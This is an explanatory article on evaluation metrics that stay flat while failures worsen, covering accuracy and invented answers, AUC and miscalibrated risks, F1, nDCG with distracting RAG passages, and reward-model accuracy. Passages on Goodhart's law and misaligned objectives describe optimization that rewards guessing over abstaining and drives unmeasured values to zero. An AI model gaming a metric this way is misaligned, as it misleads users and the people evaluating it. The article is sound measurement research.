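# Evaluation metrics that stay flat while harmful failures change

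## What it means for a metric to be blind to a failure

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a system's behaviour on a set of test cases into a number. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A system's headline metric is the score people rely on when they compare, approve, buy or advertise it. That score can stay the same while the system gets worse in a way that harms someone. For example, a medical model might begin to overstate risks, or a transcription tool might begin to add sentences that nobody spoke.

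If two assistants answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right, both have an accuracy of 80%, even if one replies "I don't know" to the remaining 20 and the other makes up false answers. A user who believes every answer would get 20 false beliefs from the second assistant and none from the first, but the accuracy score doesn't reflect this difference. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that the vast majority of popular language-model evaluations mark answers simply right or wrong, and "I don't know" typically counts as wrong.

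### What every metric ignores

A metric is invariant to a change if it gives the same value before and after that change. For example, accuracy is invariant to replacing an "I don't know" with a made-up wrong answer. Every metric has many invariances because it maps many different systems to the same number. With 100 questions and three possible outcomes for each (right, wrong, abstained), there are 5,151 possible tallies but only 101 possible values of accuracy. Twenty-one of those tallies give an accuracy of exactly 80%. The tallies also leave out which questions were answered wrong and how bad the errors were.

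Most of this loss is useful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that many evaluations use a language model to recognise, for instance, that 1.5 and 3/2 are the same answer. A metric that scored them differently would be worse. Invariance is a defect only when the change matters, which depends on what the system is for. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) points out that nobody would judge a diet by the change in the dieter's height. Height is a sound measurement, but it stays the same whether the diet works or fails.

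A metric is blind to a failure if its value does not noticeably change when that failure appears or gets worse. A failure here is a specific, stated way for the system to go wrong, such as "invents an answer when it has none". The failure has to be named because a metric can be blind to one failure and sensitive to another. Accuracy, for example, is blind to invented answers but sensitive to a fall in the number of right answers.

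For classification, where a system sorts cases into categories, Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2021) listed the properties that people want from a performance measure and proved that no single metric can have them all. They proposed a new family of measures that has all but one.

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a concept close to blindness called a dead band. The vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology defines it, in *4.17 dead band*, as the widest interval over which the measured quantity can change without a detectable change in the reading. A kitchen scale that shows nothing until the load reaches two grams has one. A large enough change will still show up in the reading, but some blind metrics miss changes of any size. The second assistant could go from zero invented answers to 20 without any change in accuracy.

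### Four sources of blindness

Some metrics are blind to a failure because their formulas don't use the information that would reveal it. Accuracy is blind to invented answers in this way. Medical risk models provide another example. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who will have the outcome above people who will not. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so if a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk fall ill. If that model starts halving every risk, the patients stay in the same order, so any score that depends only on the order doesn't change, even though doctors now see risks half as large as before. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a recommender system that had begun to show users highly repetitive content while its ranking scores remained healthy. The formulas scored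 items one at a time or averaged over users, so they didn't measure repetition within a session.

Blindness by averaging is different, because here the metric does read the failure and then loses it among other cases. If a group makes up 1% of the test set and the system starts failing on every member of it, accuracy falls by one point at most. Opposite changes can also cancel: five answers newly wrong and five newly right leave the total where it was. Pandey gives a case from a pipeline that matched clients to records. For some ambiguous clients the first step picked a near-duplicate, and every later step then worked correctly on the wrong person's profile. Aggregate accuracy did not register it, and the team took several days to notice. (Pandey's cases are a practitioner's accounts of unnamed production systems, so they illustrate the mechanisms better than they show how common they are.)

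Breaking the score down by group can reveal failures that averaging hides, but it does not help with blindness by test data, where the test set has no cases of the relevant kind. In Pandey's example, an access-control service gave different decisions on the same underlying request depending on whether it arrived through the user interface or the programming interface. A benchmark that submits each request once, by one route, cannot reveal this. A milder and probably more common version is a test set with too few hard cases. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that over-representing easy cases produces high overall scores that mask poor performance on critical subsets, so the failures appear only in production.

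Finally, a metric can be blind to a failure because of its scorer. Open-ended output such as an essay or a summary needs someone or something to score it, and the scorer may miss the failure or notice it and not mark it down. Increasingly the scorer is an LLM judge, a language model that scores the outputs of other models. LLM judges can recognize that 1.5 and 3/2 are equal, but according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they sometimes pass long answers that are wrong, even in mathematics. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) measures this blindness directly in judges that handle images as well as text, by deliberately damaging good outputs and counting how often the judge's score stays the same. When a judge scores several qualities separately, the damage counts as undetected only if none of the relevant scores changes.

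### A formal definition, and two kinds of blindness

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, puts the idea in symbols. Let *s* be the state of a system, and let *M* be a measurement function: a loss, a metric, a monitoring signal or a bundle of them. Let *D*ₒₖ be the distribution of values that *M* takes when the system is healthy. A failing state *s* shows evaluation blindness with respect to *M* if *M*(*s*) is indistinguishable from *D*ₒₖ, up to some tolerance ε, and no other signal gives the failure away. For the whole set of measurements that a team has in place, 𝓜 = {*M*₁, …, *M*ₙ}, Bajaj defines a detectability predicate:

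- δ(*s*, 𝓜) = 1 if at least one *M*ᵢ(*s*) falls outside its healthy distribution;
- δ(*s*, 𝓜) = 0 otherwise.

The failure is evaluation-blind when δ(*s*, 𝓜) = 0. It then stays hidden until someone adds a monitor, a person reads the outputs, or the harm shows up somewhere outside 𝓜. (Bajaj classes 53% of a set of 36 public incidents as silent in this way.)

This makes blindness a property of the team's whole set of metrics. Suppose the team behind the second assistant tracks only accuracy, and after an update the assistant invents answers where it used to abstain. Then δ = 0. If the team also counts "I don't know" replies, that count drops from 20 to zero and δ = 1, although accuracy alone is still blind to the change. The difference between a blind metric and a blind set of metrics matters because a headline metric is often reported without the others, so the buyer sees only the 80% accuracy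 while the team sees the whole dashboard.

The definition also needs a healthy reference, which is easy to get for a system that used to work. A system that shipped with the fault has no healthy period, so the practical substitute is to compare it with a system that doesn't have the fault.

Bajaj then separates structural blindness from incidental blindness. Let 𝓜* denote all measurements that could be computed from the signals the system makes available. Blindness is structural if δ(*s*, 𝓜*) = 0, so that no function of those signals distinguishes the failing system from a healthy one. It is incidental if δ(*s*, 𝓜) = 0 but δ(*s*, 𝓜*) = 1, meaning that a suitable check exists but nobody is running it. Turning on a known monitor can fix incidental blindness. In Bajaj's example, the operator never configured a pattern search for personal data in outputs. Fixing structural blindness requires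 a new kind of evidence, such as human ratings that no one has yet collected.

Whether the blindness is structural depends heavily on what data counts as available. If the evaluators of the two assistants kept only a column of right and wrong marks, the blindness is structural, because no analysis of that column can tell the assistants apart. If they kept the transcripts, a quick text search can.

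Bajaj's leading example shows that structural and incidental blindness can be hard to tell apart. In TRL, an open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning, a miscalculated correction term corrupted the training updates while the loss fell and the rewards rose as usual. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj calls the blindness structural, arguing that no measurement made during training could have exposed the error without that comparison. Yet Bajaj's summary of the case also lists a token-by-token audit of the faulty quantity as a way to catch it. If the training run already computes that quantity, the blindness looks incidental. The distinction is still useful, mainly because it prompts one to ask what could be computed from existing records.

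### Noise, wrong-way metrics and Goodhart's law

Random noise can also hide a failure. An assistant whose long-run accuracy is 80% will often score 77% or 83% on a given set of 100 questions, because the standard error is about four points. JCGM describes random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably when one repeats the measurement, with an average generally assumed to be zero. Adding questions therefore reduces it, and with 10,000 questions the standard error is 0.4 points. Adding questions would not help distinguish the two assistants, because both would score around 80% on a test of any size. When averaging dilutes a failure, a longer test helps only if the average changes. A one-point drop is lost in the noise on a test of 100 questions but detectable on a test of 10,000, while gains and losses that cancel exactly stay hidden however long the test.

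A metric can also move the wrong way. If two of the inventing assistant's 20 guesses happen to be right, it scores 82% against 80% for the assistant that abstains, with 18 false answers against none. Kalai and colleagues point to a similar case with real models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and has an error rate above three quarters, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains. Accuracy is worse than blind here, since anyone who follows it picks the model with more errors. Still, a metric that reliably rose with a failure would carry information about it, and one could in principle read it backwards, whereas a flat metric carries no information about the failure. The two faults also need to be counted separately, because a tally of unchanged scores, like the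 one in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, leaves out cases where a judge scores the damaged output higher.

Blindness is most easily confused with Goodhart's law, because the two often occur together. The law is usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it from a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, through a rewording by Keith Hoskin, to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it. The paper defines the metric as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the intended goal and ξ is a discrepancy, and models optimization as keeping only the cases where *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, then raising *m*. In the strong form of the law, the expected value of *G* falls to its minimum as *m* rises. In the weak form, it stays below its maximum. In the benign form, it rises to its maximum even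 though the correlation between *M* and *G* fades to zero. The benign form occurs, for example, when *G* and ξ are jointly Gaussian and *G* varies more than ξ.

All of these forms describe what happens to the goal as *M* goes up, whereas blindness concerns systems that have the same *M* and requires no optimization. Even if the two assistants came from vendors who had never seen the test, a buyer going by accuracy would have an even chance of choosing the one that invents answers.

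Optimization makes a blind metric more dangerous. If an assistant's guesses never succeed, tuning it for accuracy favours neither "I don't know" nor an invented answer, so the mix of the two can drift in either direction. If some guesses do succeed, the tuning favours guessing. This can happen even when a team doesn't train on the score. Kalai and colleagues observe that developers in effect optimize evaluation scores throughout development, when they select data, architectures and algorithms.

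*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose objective includes only *J* of the *L* attributes people value, where *J* < *L* and all the attributes compete for a limited resource. If optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to increase a measured attribute and score higher, so the state would not be final.

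Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Each attribute starts at 5, for a total of 20, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximizing the objective puts those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The measured score rises from 10 to 14.1, while total value falls from 20 to 14.1. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss is unbounded, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

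Adding the missing attributes to the objective may not fully solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same framework, finds conditions under which catastrophic proxies can exist even for an agent that cares about every attribute people do.

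## Proofs of what classification and ranking scores ignore

When a metric's formula can keep it flat while harmful failures change, a few lines of algebra can prove this without any experiment. Such proofs exist for several of the most widely used scores for risk models, classifiers and search engines.

### AUC depends only on order

AUC measures discrimination. To compute it for a medical risk model, take every possible pair of one patient who fell ill and one who stayed well. A pair counts as 1 if the model gave the ill patient the higher risk, ½ if it gave both the same risk, and 0 otherwise. AUC is the average over all pairs, so guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If *S*₁ is the score of a random ill patient and *S*₀ the score of a random well one, then

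AUC = P(*S*₁ > *S*₀) + ½ P(*S*₁ = *S*₀).

Replacing every score *S* with *h*(*S*), where *h* is any strictly increasing function, cannot change AUC. Whenever *S*₁ was larger than *S*₀, *h*(*S*₁) is larger than *h*(*S*₀), and equal scores stay equal, so every pair counts as it did before. *proxymate* (2026), which presents a toolkit for checking proxy measurements, gives this proof and adds that *h* must not create new ties. Doubling risks can create ties near the top of the scale. If a model caps its output at 100%, patients at 60% and 80% both end up at 100%, and AUC may change slightly.

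Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 100 patients, and 10 of them fall ill. It predicts a 30% risk for each of another 100, and 30 of them fall ill. Pairing each of the 40 ill patients with each of the 160 well ones makes 6,400 pairs. The ill patient has the higher risk in 2,700 pairs, the same risk in 3,000 and the lower risk in 700. Ties count as half, so AUC is (2,700 + 1,500) / 6,400 = 0.656. If an update then doubles every predicted risk, AUC stays the same because the patients' order doesn't change, but the predictions are now twice the observed rates.

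| | Original model | Every risk doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk in the two groups | 10% and 30% | 20% and 60% |
| AUC | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Average stated risk (20% fall ill) | 20% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Patients above a 15% treatment threshold | 100 | 200 |
| Net benefit at that threshold | 0.088 | 0.059 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a patient who falls ill and 0 for one who doesn't. Net benefit is the share of patients whom the model correctly selects for treatment, minus the share it wrongly selects multiplied by *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the risk threshold for treatment. After the update, doctors who treat everyone with a predicted risk above 15% treat 100 more patients, 90 of whom would have stayed well. Net benefit drops to what it would be if they treated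 everyone without a model.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, found a high AUC alongside inaccurate risks in real data on ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. (Risk models in hospitals can also drift out of calibration over the years.)

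This invariance is appropriate when only order matters. If a clinic gives its 100 appointments to the 100 patients with the highest predicted risk, doubling every prediction doesn't change who gets one. The invariance also helps locate a model's fault. As *proxymate* points out, no order-preserving correction can repair a low AUC, so a model that ranks badly needs new inputs or a replacement. A model with a good AUC and inflated risks may only need recalibration, which is much less work. Van Calster and colleagues reject the common complaint that AUC is misleading when the outcome is rare, but they want it reported with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the outcome.

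### Accuracy does not depend on confidence

Accuracy has a similar invariance. A classifier typically computes a raw score *z*ᵢ for each category and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

*T* is the temperature, which is 1 by default. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in order, so the top category and the accuracy cannot change, but the confidence does. With scores of 2 and 0, the classifier's confidence in its top category is 88% at a temperature of 1 and 98% at a temperature of 0.5.

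If the classifier is in fact right on 88% of such cases, the version at 0.5 is wrong more than six times as often as it implies. That matters if, say, a hospital or bank sends every case below 95% confidence to a person for review. The original classifier would send these cases to a reviewer, and the overconfident one would let them all through. Their accuracy is identical. (The proof assumes that the system always picks its top choice. A chatbot that samples its words at random in proportion to their probabilities does behave differently at another temperature.)

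Research on classifiers has relied heavily on accuracy. *Selecting a classification performance measure* cites a meta-analysis in which about 97% of the performance results were error rates, which are one minus accuracy and so have the same limitation. Accuracy has a related problem for reward models, which score other models' outputs during training. It records which of two answers got the higher score but not by how much.

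### What proper scoring rules recover and what they blur

The Brier score detects both the doubled risks and the inflated confidence. If a patient's true risk is *q* and the model states *p*, the expected squared error is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The term *q*(1 − *q*) comes from chance, and the model cannot change it. The other term is zero only when *p* = *q*, so predicting any other probability makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Log loss, the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, is also strictly proper. Van Calster and colleagues class AUC as only semi-proper, because the true probabilities achieve the best expected AUC, but so does any distortion of them that preserves their order.

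A strictly proper score can still move very little. In the temperature example, the Brier score rises from 0.105 to 0.115, a change readers could easily dismiss. Log loss rises from 0.37 to 0.49 because it penalises confident errors much more heavily.

A change can also improve proper scores while making accuracy worse. Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's underestimates with a standard recalibration. Every strictly proper score improved, and AUC did not change. Accuracy and F1 (another score based on yes-or-no decisions) got worse at the usual 10% threshold for advanced surgery, so a team that chose by accuracy would have rejected the better-calibrated model. Using that threshold implies that the benefit of advanced surgery on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of doing it unnecessarily, whereas accuracy counts both kinds of error equally.

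A change in the Brier score does not show what caused it. In the example with 200 patients, the original score of 0.15 comes entirely from chance within the two groups. Doubling the risks adds 0.05 of miscalibration, but only the total of 0.20 would be published. A model with perfect calibration and worse discrimination can also have a higher Brier score than the original.

Changes in the two components can cancel out. Suppose one model assigns all 200 patients a risk of 20%. This is correct on average but doesn't rank the patients, so the model's AUC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.16. Another model assigns the two groups risks of 20% and 40%. It overstates every risk by ten percentage points, but its AUC is 0.656 and its Brier score is also 0.16. If a hospital switched from the first model to the second, patients would start to receive inflated risks while the Brier score stayed flat. Although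 the Brier score is strictly proper, it misses this failure because its average combines the worse calibration with the better ranking.

Brier scores are also hard to compare across populations. A model that assigns every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients fall ill and about 0.01 when 1% do, so a low Brier score for a rare disease may reflect only the disease's rarity. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the model's score by the score of that uninformative model and subtracting the result from 1. The scaled score is 0.06 for the original model in the example and −0.25 for the doubled one, so the doubled model does worse than assigning everyone a 20% risk.

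Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that models with good discrimination or calibration after deployment can still harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients predicted to do badly, and those patients then do badly, the prediction looks accurate even if the treatment would have helped. No score that compares predictions with outcomes can reveal that harm.

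### F1 and other scores based on four counts

Many classifiers end in a yes or a no. Their results on a test set fit into a confusion matrix with four counts: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). Precision is the share of the classifier's positives that are right, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of actual positives that it finds, TP/(TP + FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

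F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The formula for F1 leaves out true negatives. If a screening test produces 80 true positives, 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, its F1 is 160/200 = 0.8, whether there are 100 true negatives or 10,000. But the test gives a false alarm to one in six healthy people in the first case and one in 501 in the second. F1 doesn't reflect this difference, which matters to anyone choosing a screening programme.

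Sokolova and Lapalme (2009), in *A systematic analysis of performance measures for classification tasks*, organised facts like this into a taxonomy. They defined a set of changes to the confusion matrix, such as swapping the roles of the two classes or altering one count while the others stay fixed, and identified the measures that each change leaves unchanged. The table applies the idea to seven common measures. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that the classifier gets right, and balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between predictions and true labels, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0.

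| Measure | Exchange the two classes | Add true negatives only | Multiply FP and TN by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | same | changes | changes |
| Precision | changes | same | changes |
| Recall | changes | same | same |
| Specificity | changes | changes | same |
| Balanced accuracy | same | changes | same |
| F1 | changes | same | changes |
| Matthews correlation | same | changes | changes |

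The last column shows the same classifier on a test set with more healthy people. Suppose the screening test with 100 true negatives is given to ten times as many healthy people and still gives one in six a false alarm. There are now 200 false positives and 1,000 true negatives. Recall and specificity stay the same, but F1 falls from 0.8 to 0.42. So a change in the test set alone can nearly halve F1, even though F1 can stay flat when the false-alarm rate drops 80-fold.

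For this reason, researchers who rebalance their data, for example by testing on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, have good reason to prefer recall, specificity, balanced accuracy or AUC. AUC compares ill patients with well ones in pairs, so the ratio between the groups doesn't affect it. Ignoring this ratio is a weakness once the test is in use. In the enlarged population, only 29% of positive results are right, down from 80%, but balanced accuracy stays the same.

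F1's invariance to true negatives is sometimes useful. A search engine correctly leaves out billions of pages for every query, and a score that gave credit for each of them would be close to perfect for any engine. Van Calster and colleagues accept that true negatives may hardly matter in some applications outside medicine, but they advise against using F1 within it. F1 was the only one of the 32 measures they reviewed that failed both of their tests. The first was whether the true probabilities give the best expected score, and the second was whether the measure clearly evaluates either statistical performance or the consequences of decisions.

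None of the seven measures reflects how bad the errors are, either. They stay the same whether the 20 missed patients have slow-growing tumours or advanced cancer.

### Why no measure has every desirable property

Since every measure in the table ignores something, one might hope to design a better one. Gösgens and colleagues, whose impossibility result came up earlier, show in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* why there is a limit. Their list of desirable properties includes these:

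- Maximal and minimal agreement: there is a fixed top score that only perfect predictions get, and a fixed bottom score that only entirely wrong ones get.
- Symmetry: exchanging the predicted labels with the true ones doesn't change the score, and neither does renaming the classes.
- Monotonicity: correcting a wrong label raises the score.
- Distance: the shortfall from a perfect score behaves like a distance. In particular, if labelling A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.
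- Constant baseline: random labels get the same expected score however many positives they contain.

The theorem is that no measure for two classes can combine monotonicity, distance and a constant baseline. The proof uses an example in which exactly one of *n* cases is truly positive. Let *c* be the score for labelling every case correctly, and *h* the score for finding the positive case but raising one false alarm. Let *m*₁ be the score for missing the positive case and raising one false alarm, and *m*₂ the score for missing it and raising two.

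Compare someone who marks one case at random with someone who marks two. The person with one guess gets *c* with probability 1/*n* and otherwise *m*₁. The person with two gets *h* with probability 2/*n* and otherwise *m*₂. A constant baseline requires the same average for both, which after multiplying by *n* gives

*c* + (*n* − 1)*m*₁ = 2*h* + (*n* − 2)*m*₂.

The distance property limits how large *h* can be. The distance between labels that mark only case 1 and labels that mark only case 2 is *c* − *m*₁. This can be no longer than the route through labels that mark both cases, which is 2(*c* − *h*), so 2*h* ≤ *c* + *m*₁. Substituting this into the equation gives *m*₁ ≤ *m*₂. Missing the case with two false alarms would then score at least as well as missing it with one, which monotonicity forbids.

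Informally, two guesses hit twice as often as one, and the distance property limits the score of a half-right answer. The averages can then be equal only if the metric penalises the extra false alarm too little.

Accuracy has monotonicity and the distance property, so it must lack a constant baseline. This causes a familiar problem in testing for rare diseases. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are ill, a test that finds 60 of the ill and raises 60 false alarms makes 100 errors, which gives it an accuracy of 99%. If the test broke and never flagged anybody, it would still make 100 errors and its accuracy would stay at 99%, but its Matthews correlation would fall from 0.54 to 0.

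Gösgens and colleagues think monotonicity is too important to lose, so they proposed a family of measures that keep it but are not distances. The family includes the Matthews correlation. A transformed version of that correlation is a distance, but its baseline is only approximately constant.

The choice of metric affects real decisions. The researchers compared six versions of a rain forecaster at the Russian company Yandex that differed only in their probability threshold for predicting rain. Accuracy and balanced accuracy disagreed 96.5% of the time about which of two versions was better. F1 and Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance agreement, disagreed 3.3% of the time. The theorem covers only yes-or-no labels, and the researchers leave AUC and log loss to future work.

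### Search scores and misleading passages

Search engines return ranked lists, and the usual score for them is nDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. A person or a model first gives each result a relevance grade, with 0 for irrelevant. The score for the top *k* results is then

DCG = Σᵢ relᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1), nDCG = DCG / IDCG,

where relᵢ is the grade of the result in position *i*, the sum runs from 1 to *k*, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ordering. The logarithm gives less weight to results further down. Some researchers replace relᵢ with 2^relᵢ − 1, among them *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026), which describes nDCG over the top ten results as the standard metric on the search benchmark BEIR.

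In both versions, a result with grade 0 adds nothing to the sum. Replacing a useless passage with a misleading one that also has grade 0 therefore cannot change nDCG, because every term in the sum stays the same, and so does the score of the best possible ordering.

For human readers this is a reasonable simplification, since they can usually skim past a bad result. But many search results now go to a language model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds passages related to a question and puts them in the model's prompt. The model then answers from all of them together. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model Falcon-3-3B was asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The first passage in the prompt gave the right answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the second mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular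 misconception. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When the second passage was instead about Willie Nelson's other songs, the model answered correctly. Both lists have a perfect nDCG of 1.

Amiraz and colleagues measured how distracting an irrelevant passage is by giving it to a model and telling the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway. When they added irrelevant passages with a distracting effect above 0.8 to a passage that did contain the answer, accuracy fell by about 6 to 11 percentage points across seven models. For the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy was 81.1% with the correct passage alone, 80.1% with a weakly distracting passage added and 75.2% with a strongly distracting one.

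Better search may make the remaining errors worse. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the list were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results to improve them, made the irrelevant passages at the top even more distracting. This makes sense because a passage that two retrieval models wrongly rank highly has a good chance of misleading the model that writes the answer. A team could therefore raise nDCG by moving relevant passages up while the remaining irrelevant ones do more damage.

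*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) tested the invariance more directly. Six models were given one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, either all weakly distracting or all strongly distracting. Every traditional search metric gives the two cases the same score, but the models' accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the strong distractors.

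In another experiment, they used two methods to choose the best five of 25 retrieved passages for each question. Both methods put all the relevant passages first, so both were perfect by traditional standards. The main difference was that the first filled the remaining places using the search engine's ranking, while the second used the least distracting passages. With Llama-3.3-70B, wrong answers fell from 9.5% with the first method to 3.0% with the second. Correct answers rose only from 78.4% to 80.2%, and the model declined to answer more often. So most of the harm that nDCG did not detect was false answers where the model should have abstained.

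Recall in retrieval, the share of relevant passages that a system finds, can also stay flat while answers get worse. In *UTILMEM*, Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026) tested assistants that answer from a long history of past conversations. They kept every relevant conversation in the prompt, so recall stayed at 100%, and added up to 40 others that used similar words but were irrelevant to the question. On a scale where 100 stands for a lightly reworded reference answer, quality fell to between 47 and 57 for three models, with most of the loss coming from the first few additions. LLM judges gave these scores, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because with ten added conversations, similar ones lowered the smallest model's score by 18.6 points more than unrelated ones did.

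Harmful passages are hard to identify by eye. Hua, Castellucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics*, combined a correct passage with either four random passages or the four that a search engine ranked highest. Phi-4 scored 91.4% with the random passages and 87.0% with the top-ranked ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B scored 88.2% and 80.3%. The search engine's relevance score is always higher for its own top passages, so here the higher-scoring passages led to worse answers. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) altered one document in contexts that contained the answer. A conflicting document cut accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 35.1% to 22.8%, yet accuracy was often higher with documents that contained a negated statement. *MUDDLE* (2026) tests such interference directly by surrounding the one relevant document with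 plausible look-alikes.

Trappolini and colleagues propose a replacement for nDCG that counts distraction. Each passage gets a utility *u*, which is the probability that the model answers when it sees that passage alone. The sign is positive if the passage is relevant and negative if it isn't. Their score, UDCG, is

UDCG = σ( (1/*k*) Σ *u*⁺ + (γ/*k*) Σ *u*⁻ ),

where *u*⁺ and *u*⁻ are the positive and negative utilities, γ is a weight that they set to ⅓, and σ is a function that squeezes the result between 0 and 1. Take one relevant passage with a utility of 0.9 and four irrelevant ones. If each of the four has a utility of −0.1, UDCG is 0.54. If each has −0.9, it is 0.49. nDCG is the same in both cases.

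Across six models and five datasets, the average rank correlation with final answer quality is about 0.54 for nDCG and 0.64 for UDCG. Much of that gain comes from grading relevant passages by how well the model can use them. On one dataset, Natural Questions, the averages are 0.52 for nDCG, 0.58 for UDCG without its distraction term and 0.61 with it. UDCG needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The tests covered only English questions with checkable answers.

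GroGU, a score from Hua and colleagues, uses no human labels. It measures how much more confident a model becomes in its answer when it has the passages. When only one of two sets of passages led to a correct answer, GroGU picked that set 66% of the time for Phi-4 and 69% for Qwen, compared with about 23% for the relevance score. But confidence-based scores have a weakness, because models tend to answer with high confidence even when a distracting passage has led them to the wrong answer, as Amiraz and colleagues found.

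## Reward-model accuracy and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to make a language model more helpful. People compare pairs of outputs to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on their choices to score the preferred outputs higher. The language model, called the policy at this stage, then writes outputs for thousands of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Benchmarks mostly rank reward models by accuracy, the share of output pairs they order correctly.

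Like AUC, reward-model accuracy ignores the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the size of those gaps affects how fast the policy improves, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and still train a policy very slowly.

### Reward variance

For a given prompt, let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy writes output *y*, let *r*(*y*) be its score, and let *V* be the policy's average score. The reward variance is

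Var = Σ π(*y*) (*r*(*y*) − *V*)².

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the reward model's scores for two outputs drawn independently from the policy. Outputs that the policy almost never produces barely affect it. The variance therefore depends on both the policy and the reward model, whereas the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is the same for every policy.

The link to training speed is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which has one parameter for each possible output and converts the parameters into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient of the average score *V* with respect to the parameter for *y* is π(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *V*), so training raises the parameters of outputs that score above average and lowers the parameters of those that score below it. The squared length of the gradient is Σ π(*y*)²(*r*(*y*) − *V*)², which cannot exceed the variance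 of the scores because π(*y*)² ≤ π(*y*). If all the likely outputs get nearly the same score, the parameters hardly move.

*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) explains that when every output gets the same reward, the rewards carry no information about which output was preferable. This is common. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small model wrote eight answers to each question during training, and in 57% of these groups the answers were all right or all wrong, so the rewards gave the model almost nothing to learn from. Some developers now choose training prompts by how much the rewards vary across answers to the same prompt.

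Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues extends the argument to ordinary language models. Let *v* be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time until the expected reward rises by a fixed amount is at least

constant × *v*^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the reward model's scores and the true reward, which is the quality people want. The proof shows that the gradient starts small and that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly and the policy can't move far. The bound's constant depends partly on how strongly the policy's outputs respond to its parameters. A large rise in that sensitivity could weaken the bound, but there was no sign in the experiments that it makes up for low variance.

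### An accurate model that trains slowly

Theorem 2 compares training the same starting policy with two different reward models. One orders every pair of outputs correctly, while the other has an accuracy of at most 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of possible outputs, so it gets nearly every pair wrong. With the accurate model, the true reward can take arbitrarily long to rise by a fixed amount. With the inaccurate one, the same rise takes time at most proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the starting probability of some particular good output.

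The accurate model squeezes all the scores into an interval of width 1/*T* without changing their order. Their variance is then at most 1/*T*², and training time grows at least in proportion to *T*, which can be arbitrarily large. The inaccurate model gives the chosen good output a score of 1 and all the others low scores in the wrong order. It ranks at most *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs correctly, but training moves probability to the good output quickly.

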